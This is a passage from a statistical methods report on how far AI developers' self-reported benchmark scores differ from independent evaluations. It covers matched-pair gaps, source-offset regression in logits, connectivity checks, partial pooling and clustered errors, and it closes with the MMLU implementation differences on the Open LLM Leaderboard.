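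The standard error of 1.0 may also be too large. At a score of 73.2%, a test with 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.1 points just from the choice of questions, since a different set could have been easier or harder. Epoch AI's standard error for Claude Opus 4.1 is similar, at 3.2, even though Epoch runs most models 16 times on this benchmark. Its standard errors therefore seem to reflect mostly the choice of questions. The developer and Epoch used the same questions, so this part of the error should largely cancel in the gap between their scores.

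The gaps support this reading. Their standard deviation is 1.6 points, smaller than any standard error in the table. The standard error of the mean, estimated from that scatter, is about 0.6.

Mistral Large also needs separate treatment because its score was not developer-reported. Mistral had not published a GPQA score for it, so Epoch used a third party's score that the company endorsed. The other seven gaps average +1.1 points, with a 95% interval from +0.2 to +2.1 based on their scatter. None of the seven is significant alone, but together they suggest that developers' scores were slightly higher. This evidence is limited to seven pairs, all for leading models on one benchmark.

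The way Epoch chose models could have made the gaps a little smaller. If "best-performing" meant the highest score in Epoch's own tests, this would have favoured models that scored high partly by chance.

### Donahue's 194 pairs

SPAR's results page, *Close, But How Close?* (2026), reports a much larger average gap of +5.0 points (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55) and no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

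The interval also indicates how much individual pairs vary. Its half-width is (6.55 − 3.51)/2 = 1.52 points, and dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of about 0.78. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the square root of the number of pairs. The implied standard deviation is therefore:

0.78 × √194 ≈ 11 points

This spread is more than twice the average gap. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, the independent score would be higher than the developer's in about a third of pairs. The real distribution has a longer positive tail, so the true share may differ, but the average gap is still a poor predictor of the gap for any one score.

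The pairs are not fully independent, since many share a model, a developer or a benchmark. For example, an evaluator's faulty answer extractor could shift every pair on one benchmark in the same direction. Whether the 11-point figure is accurate depends on how Donahue calculated the interval. If Donahue resampled pairs one at a time, the spread is about right but the interval around the mean is too narrow. If Donahue resampled whole models or benchmarks, the interval is already wider to allow for shared errors, and individual gaps vary by less than 11 points.

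Some details on the website conflict:

- The p value for the difference between American and Chinese developers is 0.29 on the results page and 0.13 on the page about the project.
- The results page counts 447 models and 291 benchmarks, whereas the other page counts 449 and 350.
- The methodology page presents a gap of +0.2 points, for MiMo-V2-Flash on GPQA Diamond, as typical of the overall mean. The reported mean is 25 times as large.

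Neither p value is significant, and the model counts may come from different snapshots. The "+0.2" matters more, because where it came from affects how one would correct scores. It may be text from an earlier version of the analysis, or it may be close to the median, since a long positive tail can pull the mean far above the median. Web searches do not turn up the full paper the site refers to, so the best check is to recompute the mean and median with the project's code, which Donahue has put on GitHub.

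Matched pairs show that the two scores differ but not why, so they do not establish "over-reporting". The developer's score can be higher because the developer scored its model generously, the evaluator's setup was faulty, or the two used legitimately different settings.

### How often parties disagree in Evaluation Cards

The Evaluation Cards reporting system flags a disagreement when scores from different parties differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, or five points for a percentage score. Reuel and colleagues report disagreement rates of 7.2% and 51.9%, which differ because they have different denominators.

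| What one case is | Cases | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model and a benchmark, with reports from more than one party | About 900 | About 65 | 7.2% |
| A model, a benchmark path and a metric, with scores from more than one organisation | 181 | 94 | 51.9% |

The first row starts from 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, of which 1.8% had reports from several parties. One combination can include several metrics or parts of a benchmark, so about 65 flagged combinations can contain 94 flagged metric groups.

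The 181 metric groups can belong to at most 181 of the roughly 900 combinations. In the other 700 or more, apparently no two organisations had scored the same metric, so the system could not have flagged a disagreement. Those combinations still count in the denominator, so 7.2% understates how often comparable scores disagree. The second rate is a closer measure.

Even so, 51.9% is not the share of developers' scores that independent tests contradict, because two outside evaluators can also disagree with each other. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the system has two outside scores for Llama 3.2: 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. Only 12 of the 401 models with MMLU-Pro results had both developer and third-party scores.

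Errors in matching benchmark names can create further disagreements. The threshold is also not adjusted for random error. On a 30-question mathematics contest, a difference of two correct answers changes the score by 6.7 points, which is enough to trigger the flag.

The flag also doesn't show whether the developer's score is higher or lower than the independent one. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, LLM Stats lists 84.7% and Artificial Analysis lists 98.9%. LLM Stats collects developers' scores, so if this one came from OpenAI, the developer's score is 14.2 points lower than the independent one.

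Large disagreements are still common in both big datasets. If Donahue's gaps were normally distributed with the same mean and spread, about two-thirds would be larger than five points in either direction. None of Epoch's eight gaps is that large.

### Why the estimates differ

The two means could differ by chance, because of which pairs were chosen. If Epoch had drawn eight pairs at random from a population with a spread of 11 points, their average would have a standard error of 3.8 points. Epoch's +0.7 is only about 1.1 standard errors below Donahue's +5.0.

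The difference in spread is harder to attribute to chance. Epoch's eight gaps have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and eight random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 11 points would almost never be so close together. Such close agreement would be more likely if most of Donahue's gaps are near zero and a few are very large. Otherwise, the GPQA pairs must differ systematically from the rest.

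The mix of benchmarks is a likely reason. Running GPQA Diamond takes only a prompt and a way to read the answer. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for the open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold alone moved scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own API and a standard one.

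Anthropic adds that results on agent tests can depend on infrastructure such as hardware and network capacity. A developer can reserve machines for its own tests, which outside evaluators cannot easily do.

A rough check can use ten GPQA pairs: Epoch's seven true developer pairs, Kimi K3 (+0.4), MiMo-V2-Flash (+0.2) and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic's score was 10 points above Epoch's. The mean gap is +1.9 points and the median is about +0.9, both well below 5.0. Subtracting five points from each developer's score would move eight of the ten further from the independent result. These pairs are not a random sample, so a better test would compare the mean gap for all the GPQA pairs in Donahue's dataset with the mean gap on other benchmarks.

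GPQA also leaves little room for gaps among the newest models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a top score of 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra, so no developer could report a score more than 3.7 points higher.

The choice of models also affects the measured gap. The nine pairs without Claude 3.5 Sonnet average +1.0, so one older model almost doubles the mean. Epoch included only one leading model per developer, whereas Donahue included many more. Donahue's audit also found a bias towards reasoning variants of models, which could create false gaps if the independent score came from a variant that reasoned less. Restricting Donahue's pairs to each developer's best model would show how much of the 5.0 points comes from the choice of models.

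Differences in settings can make developer scores higher than those from independent reruns without any intention to mislead. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and similar uses, and found that most had reported scores above their median across plausible prompts. A developer may publish the result from the prompt that worked best during development. An evaluator who uses one standard prompt for every model will then tend to get a lower score.

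An evaluator can also use the developer's prompt, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. Either choice is defensible, but they produce different gaps for the same model. To test the effect of settings in Donahue's data, an analyst could compare the mean gaps in gold and bronze pairs. A much smaller gap in gold pairs would suggest that settings are a major cause, provided that real metadata supported the gold labels.

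Some agreement on GPQA arises because evaluators use developers' scores to check their own setups. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 results for GLM-5.2 to rule out configuration errors. It did the same with GPQA Diamond for DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI also describes trying to replicate known scores when it tests open models. If the first run comes out several points low, the evaluator will probably look for a fault and try again. This is good practice, but the evaluator's published score is then not fully independent of the developer's, and the gap between them will tend towards zero.

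Matched pairs also can't measure the effect of a developer's choice of which benchmarks to publish, because a benchmark without a developer's score produces no pair. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's wider set of benchmarks, chosen in advance, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. This difference would remain even if every score in DeepSeek's report were accurate.

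## Estimating a source offset

Matched pairs show gaps only for scores that two parties both measured. Correcting a developer's score that nobody has rerun requires a source offset, the average amount by which one source's scores exceed another's for the same configuration and benchmark. A regression can estimate source offsets and capabilities together if the sources overlap in the right way.

### The offset equation

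The capability equation needs one more term:

score(m, b, s) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b) + γ_s)

Here s is the source and γ_s (gamma) is its offset. A positive offset means the source tends to report higher scores than the reference source for the same configuration. The offset combines everything that differs between the two sources, including their harnesses unless those have their own terms.

The analyst fixes the offset of one source, the reference source, at zero. Some such choice is needed because adding the same amount to every offset and raising each benchmark's difficulty to compensate would leave the predictions unchanged. An independent evaluator with many scores is a convenient reference. The developers' offset then measures how far their scores lie above the evaluator's, though the evaluator's scores may not be correct.

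Because the offset sits inside the sigmoid, its unit is the logit. The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), which reverses the sigmoid. The same five points are worth more logits near the top of the scale:

| Change in score | Logit before | Logit after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 70% to 75% | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| 90% to 95% | 2.20 | 2.94 | 0.75 |

A constant offset in logits suits benchmark scores better than one in percentage points, because the same gain in points means more at high scores. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of wrong answers, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. A constant offset in points can also produce impossible scores, since adding five points to 97% gives 102%. An offset of 0.20 logits raises 50% to 55%, 90% to 91.7% and 97% to 97.5%.

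Dividing an offset by the benchmark's slope converts it into units of capability. An offset of 0.20 logits equals about one ECI point on ARC-AGI, where the slope is 0.21, and 2.5 points on WeirdML, where the slope is 0.08. An analyst could instead put the offset inside the brackets, as α_b (C_m − D_b + γ_s), so that it corresponds to the same amount of capability on every benchmark. Both versions could be fitted to matched pairs from benchmarks with different slopes to see which fits better.

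### A worked example

Suppose developers have published scores for models A to D on one benchmark, and an independent evaluator has tested A, B, C and a fifth model, E.

| Model | Developer | Independent | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 80% | 4 | 0.272 |
| B | 78% | 75% | 3 | 0.167 |
| C | 71% | 69% | 2 | 0.095 |
| D | 80% | – | – | – |
| E | – | 78% | – | – |

D's published score is 80%, two points above E's. Subtracting the mean gap for A, B and C, which is three points, lowers D's score to 77%, one point below E's.

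The correction has two sources of error. The mean gap is uncertain because it comes from only three pairs, and D's own gap may differ from the mean. The three gaps have a standard deviation of one point, so the standard error of the prediction for D is:

1 × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 1.2 points

D's corrected score is therefore less than one standard error below E's, and the order of the two models remains unresolved.

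In logits, the same calculation subtracts the mean gap of 0.178 from D's logit of 1.386, giving 1.208, which converts back to 77.0%. The table compares the two versions. The last two rows assume normally distributed gaps and use the t distribution with two degrees of freedom because there are only three pairs.

| | In points | In logits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 3.0 | 0.178 |
| Standard deviation of gaps | 1.0 | 0.089 |
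| D's corrected score | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Standard error of prediction | 1.2 points | 0.103, or about 1.8 points |
| 95% interval for D | 72% to 82% | 68% to 84% |
| Chance that D would outscore E | 24% | 32% |

The corrected scores agree because D lies in the middle of the range that the pairs cover. Outside that range they differ. For example, a developer's score of 97% would become 94% with an offset in percentage points and 96.4% with an offset in logits.

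The logit estimate is less precise in this example because the largest gap happened to come from the highest-scoring model. Three pairs are too few to show that points are the better scale. The argument for logits is based on how scores behave near 0% and 100%, so it matters most for datasets that include nearly saturated benchmarks.

### House effects, firm effects and severe judges

Researchers in three other fields developed the same method for their own data. In *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, Jackman (2005) applied it to 66 polls by five organisations before the 2004 Australian election. The model treats each poll result as the sum of true support on that day, a constant bias for the polling organisation (its "house effect") and sampling error. Some of the estimated house effects were large. One internet poll understated support for the governing Coalition by an average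 of 5.7 percentage points, while the polling company Galaxy was almost exactly right.

Jackman could measure these biases because the election showed the true level of support. He wrote that without this anchor "the model unravels". AI benchmarks have no equivalent of an election result, so an analyst can estimate how far developers' scores lie above an evaluator's, but not how far either lies from the true score.

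Assuming that the sources' errors average out to zero can be an unreliable substitute. Jackman made that assumption before the election, but the result showed that the five organisations had understated the Coalition's support by 2.8 points on average.

Labour economists face a similar problem when they explain why some firms pay more than others. A firm's wages may be high because it pays more for the same worker or because it employs people who would earn a lot anywhere. *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms* (Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis, 1999) uses records for over one million French workers to divide pay into a part due to the worker and a part due to the firm. Workers who change employers make it possible to separate the two, much as configurations tested by two sources do for benchmark scores.

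Earlier estimates of French firm effects were approximate because the computers of the time could not solve the full regression. Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz (2002), in *Computing Person and Firm Effects Using Linked Longitudinal Employer-Employee Data*, solved it and found that the exact effects had a correlation of only 0.18 with the approximate ones. Benchmark datasets are small enough for the regression to be solved exactly, so there is no need to estimate capabilities first and then offsets from the residuals.

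The closest precedent comes from educational testing, where some judges mark more harshly than others. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, added a severity term for each judge to a model with terms for the examinee's ability and the item's difficulty. The terms combine in logits, as in the offset equation, except that severity has the opposite sign. In its *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, the software publisher Winsteps credits the general model to Linacre's 1989 work.

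Linacre and colleagues tried the model on a certification exam with 287 examinees and 15 trained judges. The judges' severity ranged from −0.35 to 0.51 logits. One examinee had a raw score of 25 out of 45 and another had 33, yet their estimated abilities were almost equal once the model adjusted for the severity of the judges who had marked them.

The estimates also depended on how Linacre and colleagues modeled the judges. When they let each judge use the rating scale differently, the harshest judge's severity rose from 0.51 to 0.90. For benchmarks, the equivalent would be a separate slope for each source. Few datasets have enough matched pairs to estimate one, but a plot of the gaps against the scores can show whether a constant offset is reasonable.

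### One source for a whole benchmark

Whether an offset can be estimated depends on who scored what. Suppose one source ran every test on a benchmark. Its offset then appears in every score, and the equation can be rearranged:

α_b (C_m − D_b) + γ_s = α_b (C_m − D′_b), where D′_b = D_b − γ_s/α_b

The right-hand side replaces the offset with a different difficulty. Both sides give the same predictions for every model, so we cannot tell a lenient source from an easy benchmark using the data. For example, if the source of the ARC-AGI scores had an offset of 0.20 logits, the benchmark would seem about one ECI point easier than with the reference source.

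Linacre and colleagues describe the same problem for a panel where one judge marks every answer to one question and a second judge marks every answer to another. A difference in average marks could then come from the questions or the judges.

This is mostly harmless for ranking models if the source treats every model alike. The 13 benchmarks that Epoch AI runs itself for the ECI should meet this condition. The estimated difficulties are less reliable, because a difference between two benchmarks with different sources can partly reflect a difference between the sources.

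### Developers that score only their own models

On a benchmark with only developer-reported scores, the difficulty also absorbs any inflation that all developers share.

An inflation that differs between developers is a more serious problem. Let γ_d be the offset of developer d, which has scored only its own models. If all the benchmarks have the same slope α, then:

α (C_m − D_b) + γ_d = α (C′_m − D_b), where C′_m = C_m + γ_d/α

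All of the developer's models seem more capable by γ_d/α. With a slope α of 0.1, an offset γ_d of 0.3 logits would add three ECI points to each model. More self-reported scores would not reveal the error, because they would all contain it.

*Subset connectedness*, part of the manual for Winsteps' rating software, describes a similar problem. If a statistical model has one term for a student called John and another for male students, the software cannot separate their effects on John's result. One remedy in the manual is to assume that male and female students have the same average ability. The equivalent for AI developers would be to assume that every company's models are equally capable on average, which is usually one of the things the analyst wants to find out.

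The algebra is exact only when the slopes are equal. When they differ, a constant offset in logits adds more apparent capability on benchmarks with shallow slopes than on those with steep ones, and a regression could use that pattern to estimate γ_d. This evidence is weak because the same pattern would appear if a developer's models were actually better at the tasks in the shallow benchmarks.

Independent scores on other benchmarks provide only indirect evidence of a source offset. A developer's models might do better on the benchmarks it reports itself than their independent scores elsewhere predict, but real specialisation can also cause this. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than their fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. They took this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises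 its models more for code.

### Configurations with more than one source

Overlap, the set of configurations scored by more than one source, can separate these effects. The best kind is a matched pair, where both sources used the same benchmark. In the difference between the two logits, the capability and difficulty cancel:

[α_b (C_m − D_b) + γ_d] − [α_b (C_m − D_b) + 0] = γ_d

The estimate does not depend on the slope, or on the assumption that a single number can describe a model's capability.

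A source offset can also be estimated from evaluators who share models and benchmarks but never test the same model on the same benchmark. In the certification exam, only one judge marked each answer, but the judges rotated so that three of them marked each examinee and every judge marked all 15 questions. This separated the judges' severity from the questions' difficulty. The AI equivalent would be two evaluators who swap benchmarks between models. The first might test model A on a mathematics benchmark and model B on a coding benchmark, while the second does the reverse. Each model and each benchmark then has scores from both evaluators. The estimate relies on the capability equation to predict what each evaluator would have found on the other's tests, so it is vulnerable to the specialisation problem, and matched pairs are safer where they exist.

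If two evaluators test the same models but share no benchmarks, their source offsets cannot be separated from the benchmarks' difficulties. The difficulty estimate for each benchmark absorbs the offset of the evaluator that ran it.

### A check for disconnected groups

Before fitting any offsets, an analyst should check which sources the data connect. Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz give a simple procedure for workers and firms. In the version below for benchmark scores, a "cell" is one configuration on one benchmark version:

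1. Put any source that has no group into a new group.
2. Add every cell that a source in the group has scored.
3. Add every source that has scored a cell in the group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new joins.
5. Return to step 1 until every source has a group.

Here is a small example with five sources and five cells, all on one benchmark:

| Source | Models scored | Group |
|---|---|---|
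| Developer P | P1, P2 | 1 |
| Evaluator V | P1, Q1 | 1 |
| Developer Q | Q1, Q2 | 1 |
| Developer R | R1 | 2 |
| Evaluator W | R1 | 2 |

P and Q never scored the same model, but V tested one of P's models and one of Q's, so all three can be compared. R can also be compared with W, but not with P, because nothing connects the two groups. Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz show that the number of effects that can be estimated is the number of workers plus the number of firms minus the number of groups. In this example, that is 5 + 5 − 2 = 8.

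The analyst could merge the groups by recording evaluators V and W as one source called "independent". This is often reasonable, but the groups are then connected by an assumption that V and W are equally strict. The analyst should state that assumption and, if possible, find a configuration that both have tested.

The procedure looks only for matched pairs, so it misses connections across benchmarks. Winsteps' *Subset connection demonstration* describes a broader check for data with three kinds of element, here models, benchmarks and sources. The check merges two lists of records when they share elements of two kinds, such as a model and a benchmark. It can still miss some unusual connections.

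A more complete test uses the rank of a matrix, meaning the number of its columns that carry separate information. The matrix has one row per score and one column for each model, benchmark and source, with a 1 wherever a score involves that item and a 0 elsewhere. If the data are sufficient to estimate every offset relative to the reference source, removing the source columns lowers the rank by the number of sources minus one. A smaller drop means that at least one difference between sources cannot be estimated. The test treats all slopes as equal, so it ignores the weak evidence that differing slopes provide.

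This check is important because the fitting software may report a definite-looking offset without warning, even when the data contain no information about it. This can happen with the penalty on large parameter values that Ho and colleagues used to fit their equation, and with the prior distributions in Bayesian models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a model of agent leaderboards. The model's priors can produce an estimate for a poorly supported comparison, but they cannot connect groups that the data leave separate.

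If the groups are disconnected, the best remedy is a new test. In the example, a single run of R1 by evaluator V would join them. Otherwise the analyst has to add an assumption, such as that the two groups have equal average capability. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, warns that such constraints are always partly arbitrary and will favour some of the people measured over others.

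### Offsets that vary by developer and benchmark

A single offset for all developers is probably too simple, because developers use different test setups and some benchmarks allow more variation in setup than others. A separate offset for each developer on each benchmark would be hard to estimate, because most of those combinations have few or no matched pairs.

Estimates from few pairs also exaggerate the differences between developers, since chance alone will give some developers very high or low averages. Similarly, in worker-firm models, the estimated firm effects vary more than the true ones when few workers change employers.

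Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates all the offsets together and pulls those with little data towards the average. For developer d on benchmark b, the offset becomes:

γ_db = μ + u_d + v_b

Here μ is the average offset of all developers relative to the reference source, and u_d and v_b are the developer's and the benchmark's departures from that average. The model treats the u values as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ (tau), which it estimates from the data. The v values have their own standard deviation. With enough data, a further term could allow for particular combinations of developer and benchmark.

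To see how this works for one developer, ignore the benchmark term and use points for simplicity. If the developer has n matched pairs with a mean gap of ȳ, and individual gaps have a standard deviation of σ_g around the developer's own offset, the partially pooled estimate is:

μ + λ(ȳ − μ), where λ = τ²/(τ² + σ_g²/n)

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a developer has four pairs with a mean gap of +9 points, while the overall mean is +5. Let the spread between developers be 3 points and the spread of individual gaps 11, similar to that in Donahue's data. Then:

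λ = 9/(9 + 121/4) = 9/39.25 ≈ 0.23

The estimate is 5 + 0.23 × 4, or about +5.9 points. Four noisy pairs are weak evidence that this developer differs from the rest, so most of its apparent excess disappears. With the same mean gap and more pairs, the estimate would move towards +9:

| Matched pairs | Weight on the developer's own mean | Estimated offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +5.0 |
| 4 | 0.23 | +5.9 |
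| 13 | 0.49 | +7.0 |
| 40 | 0.75 | +8.0 |
| 100 | 0.88 | +8.5 |

A developer needs about 13 pairs before its own results count for half of its estimated offset. Donahue's dataset has 194 pairs across all developers, so many developers probably have fewer than 13.

The estimated offset depends heavily on τ, the spread between developers. With four pairs, the estimate would be +5.1 if τ were 1 point and +7.2 if it were 6. A simple way to estimate τ² is to take the variance of the developers' mean gaps and subtract the part that random error alone would produce. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses this approach for a related correction to capability estimates and sets the result to zero if it is negative. When there are only a few developers, τ is very uncertain, so it is better to fit a full Bayesian model, which averages over the plausible values of τ, or at least to report the offsets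 under several values.

Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the gaps, the analyst has no reason to expect one developer's offset to be higher than another's. A known difference, such as some developers using custom scaffolds, should have its own term in the model. Otherwise the model will pull unlike developers towards a common average that describes neither group.

### Clustered errors

The usual formula for a standard error assumes that matched pairs are independent, but pairs that share a developer, a benchmark or a model tend to have correlated errors.

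When the groups are similar in size, the true variance of the mean is about 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what the usual formula gives, where k is the number of pairs per group and ρ is the correlation between gaps in the same group. Donahue's data has about 13 pairs per benchmark, so a correlation of only 0.07 would give a factor of 1.84 and raise the standard error by 36%. If the published interval for the mean gap of +5.0 treats the pairs as independent, its standard error would rise from 0.78 to about 1.06 points, and the 95% interval would widen to roughly 2.9 to 7.1.

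One solution is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups. The analyst draws developers at random with replacement, keeps all of each developer's pairs, recalculates the offset, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of these offsets gives the standard error. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) resamples its 25 models 2,000 times in a cluster bootstrap of 906 ratings of AI models, and also reports standard errors clustered by model.

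Another option is to leave out one developer at a time. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) does this for 17 developers to see whether any of them has too much influence on estimates of question difficulty. A large change in the average source offset after removing one developer would mean that the average mostly describes that developer.

Both methods are unreliable when there are few groups, and resampling developers does not account for errors that pairs share through a benchmark. A model with random terms for developers and benchmarks, like the one above, accounts for errors shared through either.

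A fit that includes capabilities also needs a term for each combination of model and benchmark. Suppose a model is unusually good at chess, and both its developer and an independent evaluator test it on a chess benchmark. Both scores will be high for the same reason, but without the extra term, the fit would treat them as two independent measurements of general capability.

### Carrying the uncertainty into final scores

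Subtracting an estimated offset and then treating the corrected scores as exact makes the final results look too precise. In the partial pooling example, the offset of +5.9 points has a standard error of:

√(1/(1/9 + 4/121)) ≈ 2.6 points

The offset's standard error of 2.6 points treats the overall mean and both spreads as known, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Uncertainty in the offset adds little to the error of a single corrected score, because individual gaps have a standard deviation of 11 points around the developer's offset. The combined standard error is √(11² + 2.6²), or 11.3 points.

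The offset matters more when a model's capability depends on many developer-reported scores. The individual departures partly cancel in the average, but an error in the offset affects every score in the same direction:

| Developer scores averaged | Standard error if the offset were exact | Standard error with the offset's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 40 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
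| 100 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

However many scores the developer publishes, the standard error cannot fall below 2.6 points. Only more matched pairs can reduce that part.

The shared error cancels when both models in a comparison have scores from the same developer on the same benchmarks, but it remains when one model has developer-reported scores and the other has independent ones. Separate error bars are therefore not enough to judge a difference between two models, and the analyst has to calculate the uncertainty of the difference.

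Simulation can handle all of this:

1. Draw one complete set of offsets from their estimated joint distribution.
2. Subtract them from the logits of the developer-reported scores, using the same draw for every score that shares an offset.
3. Refit the capability equation, with a noise level that allows for individual gaps, and save the results.
4. Repeat many times and combine the results.

Rubin's rules, a standard method for combining results from repeated draws, give the total variance as W + (1 + 1/L)B, where W is the average variance within a fit, B is the variance of the estimates between fits, and L is the number of draws. If a model's ECI has a standard error of 1.0 within each of 20 fits, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.8 between fits, the total standard error is √(1 + 1.05 × 0.64), or about 1.3.

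A Bayesian model that includes the offsets does the same in one step, because every draw from it contains a full set of offsets and capabilities. Epoch AI's current index already uses such draws. It sets the scale with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 in every draw, so those two models have no error bars. Any uncertainty that the offsets added to either model's scores would appear in the other models' intervals.

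Using corrected capabilities in another regression can weaken the estimated relationship. Zhu estimates how AI prices depend on capability and represents the uncertainty in capability with 20 draws per AI model. Because the draws use benchmark scores but not prices, the estimated relationship is only 0.61 times as large as it is without the draws. Relating corrected capabilities to cost or training compute could cause the same problem. A single statistical model that includes both the scores and the outcome avoids it.

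### Published refits

Literature searches found no published refit of a capability index that includes source effects. The searches may have missed one, but the main fits have no term for source. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark results from 2,604 known scores, lists its mix of vendor and third-party numbers as a limitation and does not correct for it.

Zhu's study comes closest. It fits a new capability scale to 4,605 scores, mostly from Epoch's data, and reports where they came from:

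| Origin | Share of scores |
|---|---|
| Third-party leaderboards | 33.9% |
| Model developers | 26.0% |
| Epoch's own evaluations | 23.3% |
| Unattributed | 16.8% |

Developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, compared with 19% on the rest. The fit has no term for the source of a score, so any inflation in the developers' scores on those ten benchmarks affects how the scale links the older models to the newer ones.

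Zhu tested whether models with the same estimated capability scored differently on the ten linking benchmarks depending on their developer. One version of the test used only scores from Epoch's own runs, to hold the tester constant. Seven of the ten benchmarks had no such scores. Of the other three, GPQA Diamond and a mock version of the AIME contest showed a difference between developers, and MATH Level 5 did not.

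Self-reporting cannot have affected those scores directly, because Epoch ran the evaluations. It could still have contributed to the result, since inflated scores on other benchmarks would raise the capability estimates used in the test. Real differences in what the models are good at would also explain the result.

The same data could support a first attempt at a refit. Zhu counts 3,796 model-benchmark combinations, 357 of which have more than one published score. At most 357 combinations could therefore supply matched pairs, and possibly fewer, because some of the repeated scores may come from the same source or from different settings. The refit would have to start from the individual scores because Epoch's index keeps only a model's highest result on each benchmark. If that rule covered both scores in a matched pair, it would discard the lower one, and the evidence about the offset would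 be lost.

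## Separating the testing software from who ran the test

Splitting a source offset into a software part and a tester part takes extra data, and the analyst first has to decide what the corrected scores should represent.

### The reference condition

The reference condition is the test setup to which the analyst adjusts every score. It can be either a standard setup, with the same harness, tools and budget for every model, or the setup that lets a competent tester get the best performance from each model.

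A standard setup makes comparisons fairer, because no model benefits from a tester who worked harder on it. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, for example, uses one setup for all models on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult coding tasks. Epoch AI warns that testers who customise the harness for each model risk hill-climbing, or adjusting the setup until the score rises. However, no setup is neutral, because a plain scaffold may suit one model and hold back another whose developer trained it with different tools.

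The argument for measuring best performance is that skilled users and people who want to misuse a model will not stop at a plain setup. Epoch AI suggests measuring it with leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But the result depends on how hard the tester tried, so a best-performance score should be reported with its token budget. Future AGI's *Coding Agent Harness Benchmarks*, an article from a company that sells evaluation tools, cites a UK government cyber test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

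Picking the best of several results also biases the score upward. If four setups were equally good and each result had a random error of 1.5 points, the highest of the four would be about 1.5 points too high on average. Running the winning setup again and using the new score removes this bias.

Independent runs can fall short of either reference. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes gave two models, E and F, hacking challenges from two benchmarks. On one, Intercode, a keyword search found signs of environment faults, such as missing files or failed downloads, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The tasks were still solvable by other routes, so some of those attempts would have failed anyway. But the faults probably lowered both models' scores, perhaps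 by different amounts.

Developers can err in the other direction, for instance by counting extra attempts. In the same exercise, Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some of its ten attempts but not on others. A tester who counted a task as passed if any of the ten attempts succeeded would credit the model with all 45.

The choice of reference changes what an offset means. Suppose a developer's scores average 0.20 logits above an evaluator's. If the evaluator's standard setup is the reference, the correction lowers the developer's scores by 0.20. If the reference is best performance and the evaluator's weak prompts caused the gap, the correction raises the evaluator's scores by 0.20. Both corrections leave the same differences between models in logits, but they give different absolute scores, which can affect whether a model is counted as having passed 80%. When the gap varies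 from model to model, the choice of reference can also change the ranking.

### Three implementations of MMLU

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower there on MMLU than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to software. Three implementations graded the same four-option questions in different ways:

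- The original code, from the benchmark's creators, compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and ignored every other possible output.
- HELM, from Stanford, required the model to generate the correct letter.
- EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the full answers, including their text.

Hugging Face ran all three on eight models. The last column below is the lm-eval-harness score minus the original score.

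| Model | Original | HELM | lm-eval-harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% | −14.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% | −12.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% | −3.1 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% | −9.3 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% | −0.9 |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% | +7.1 |
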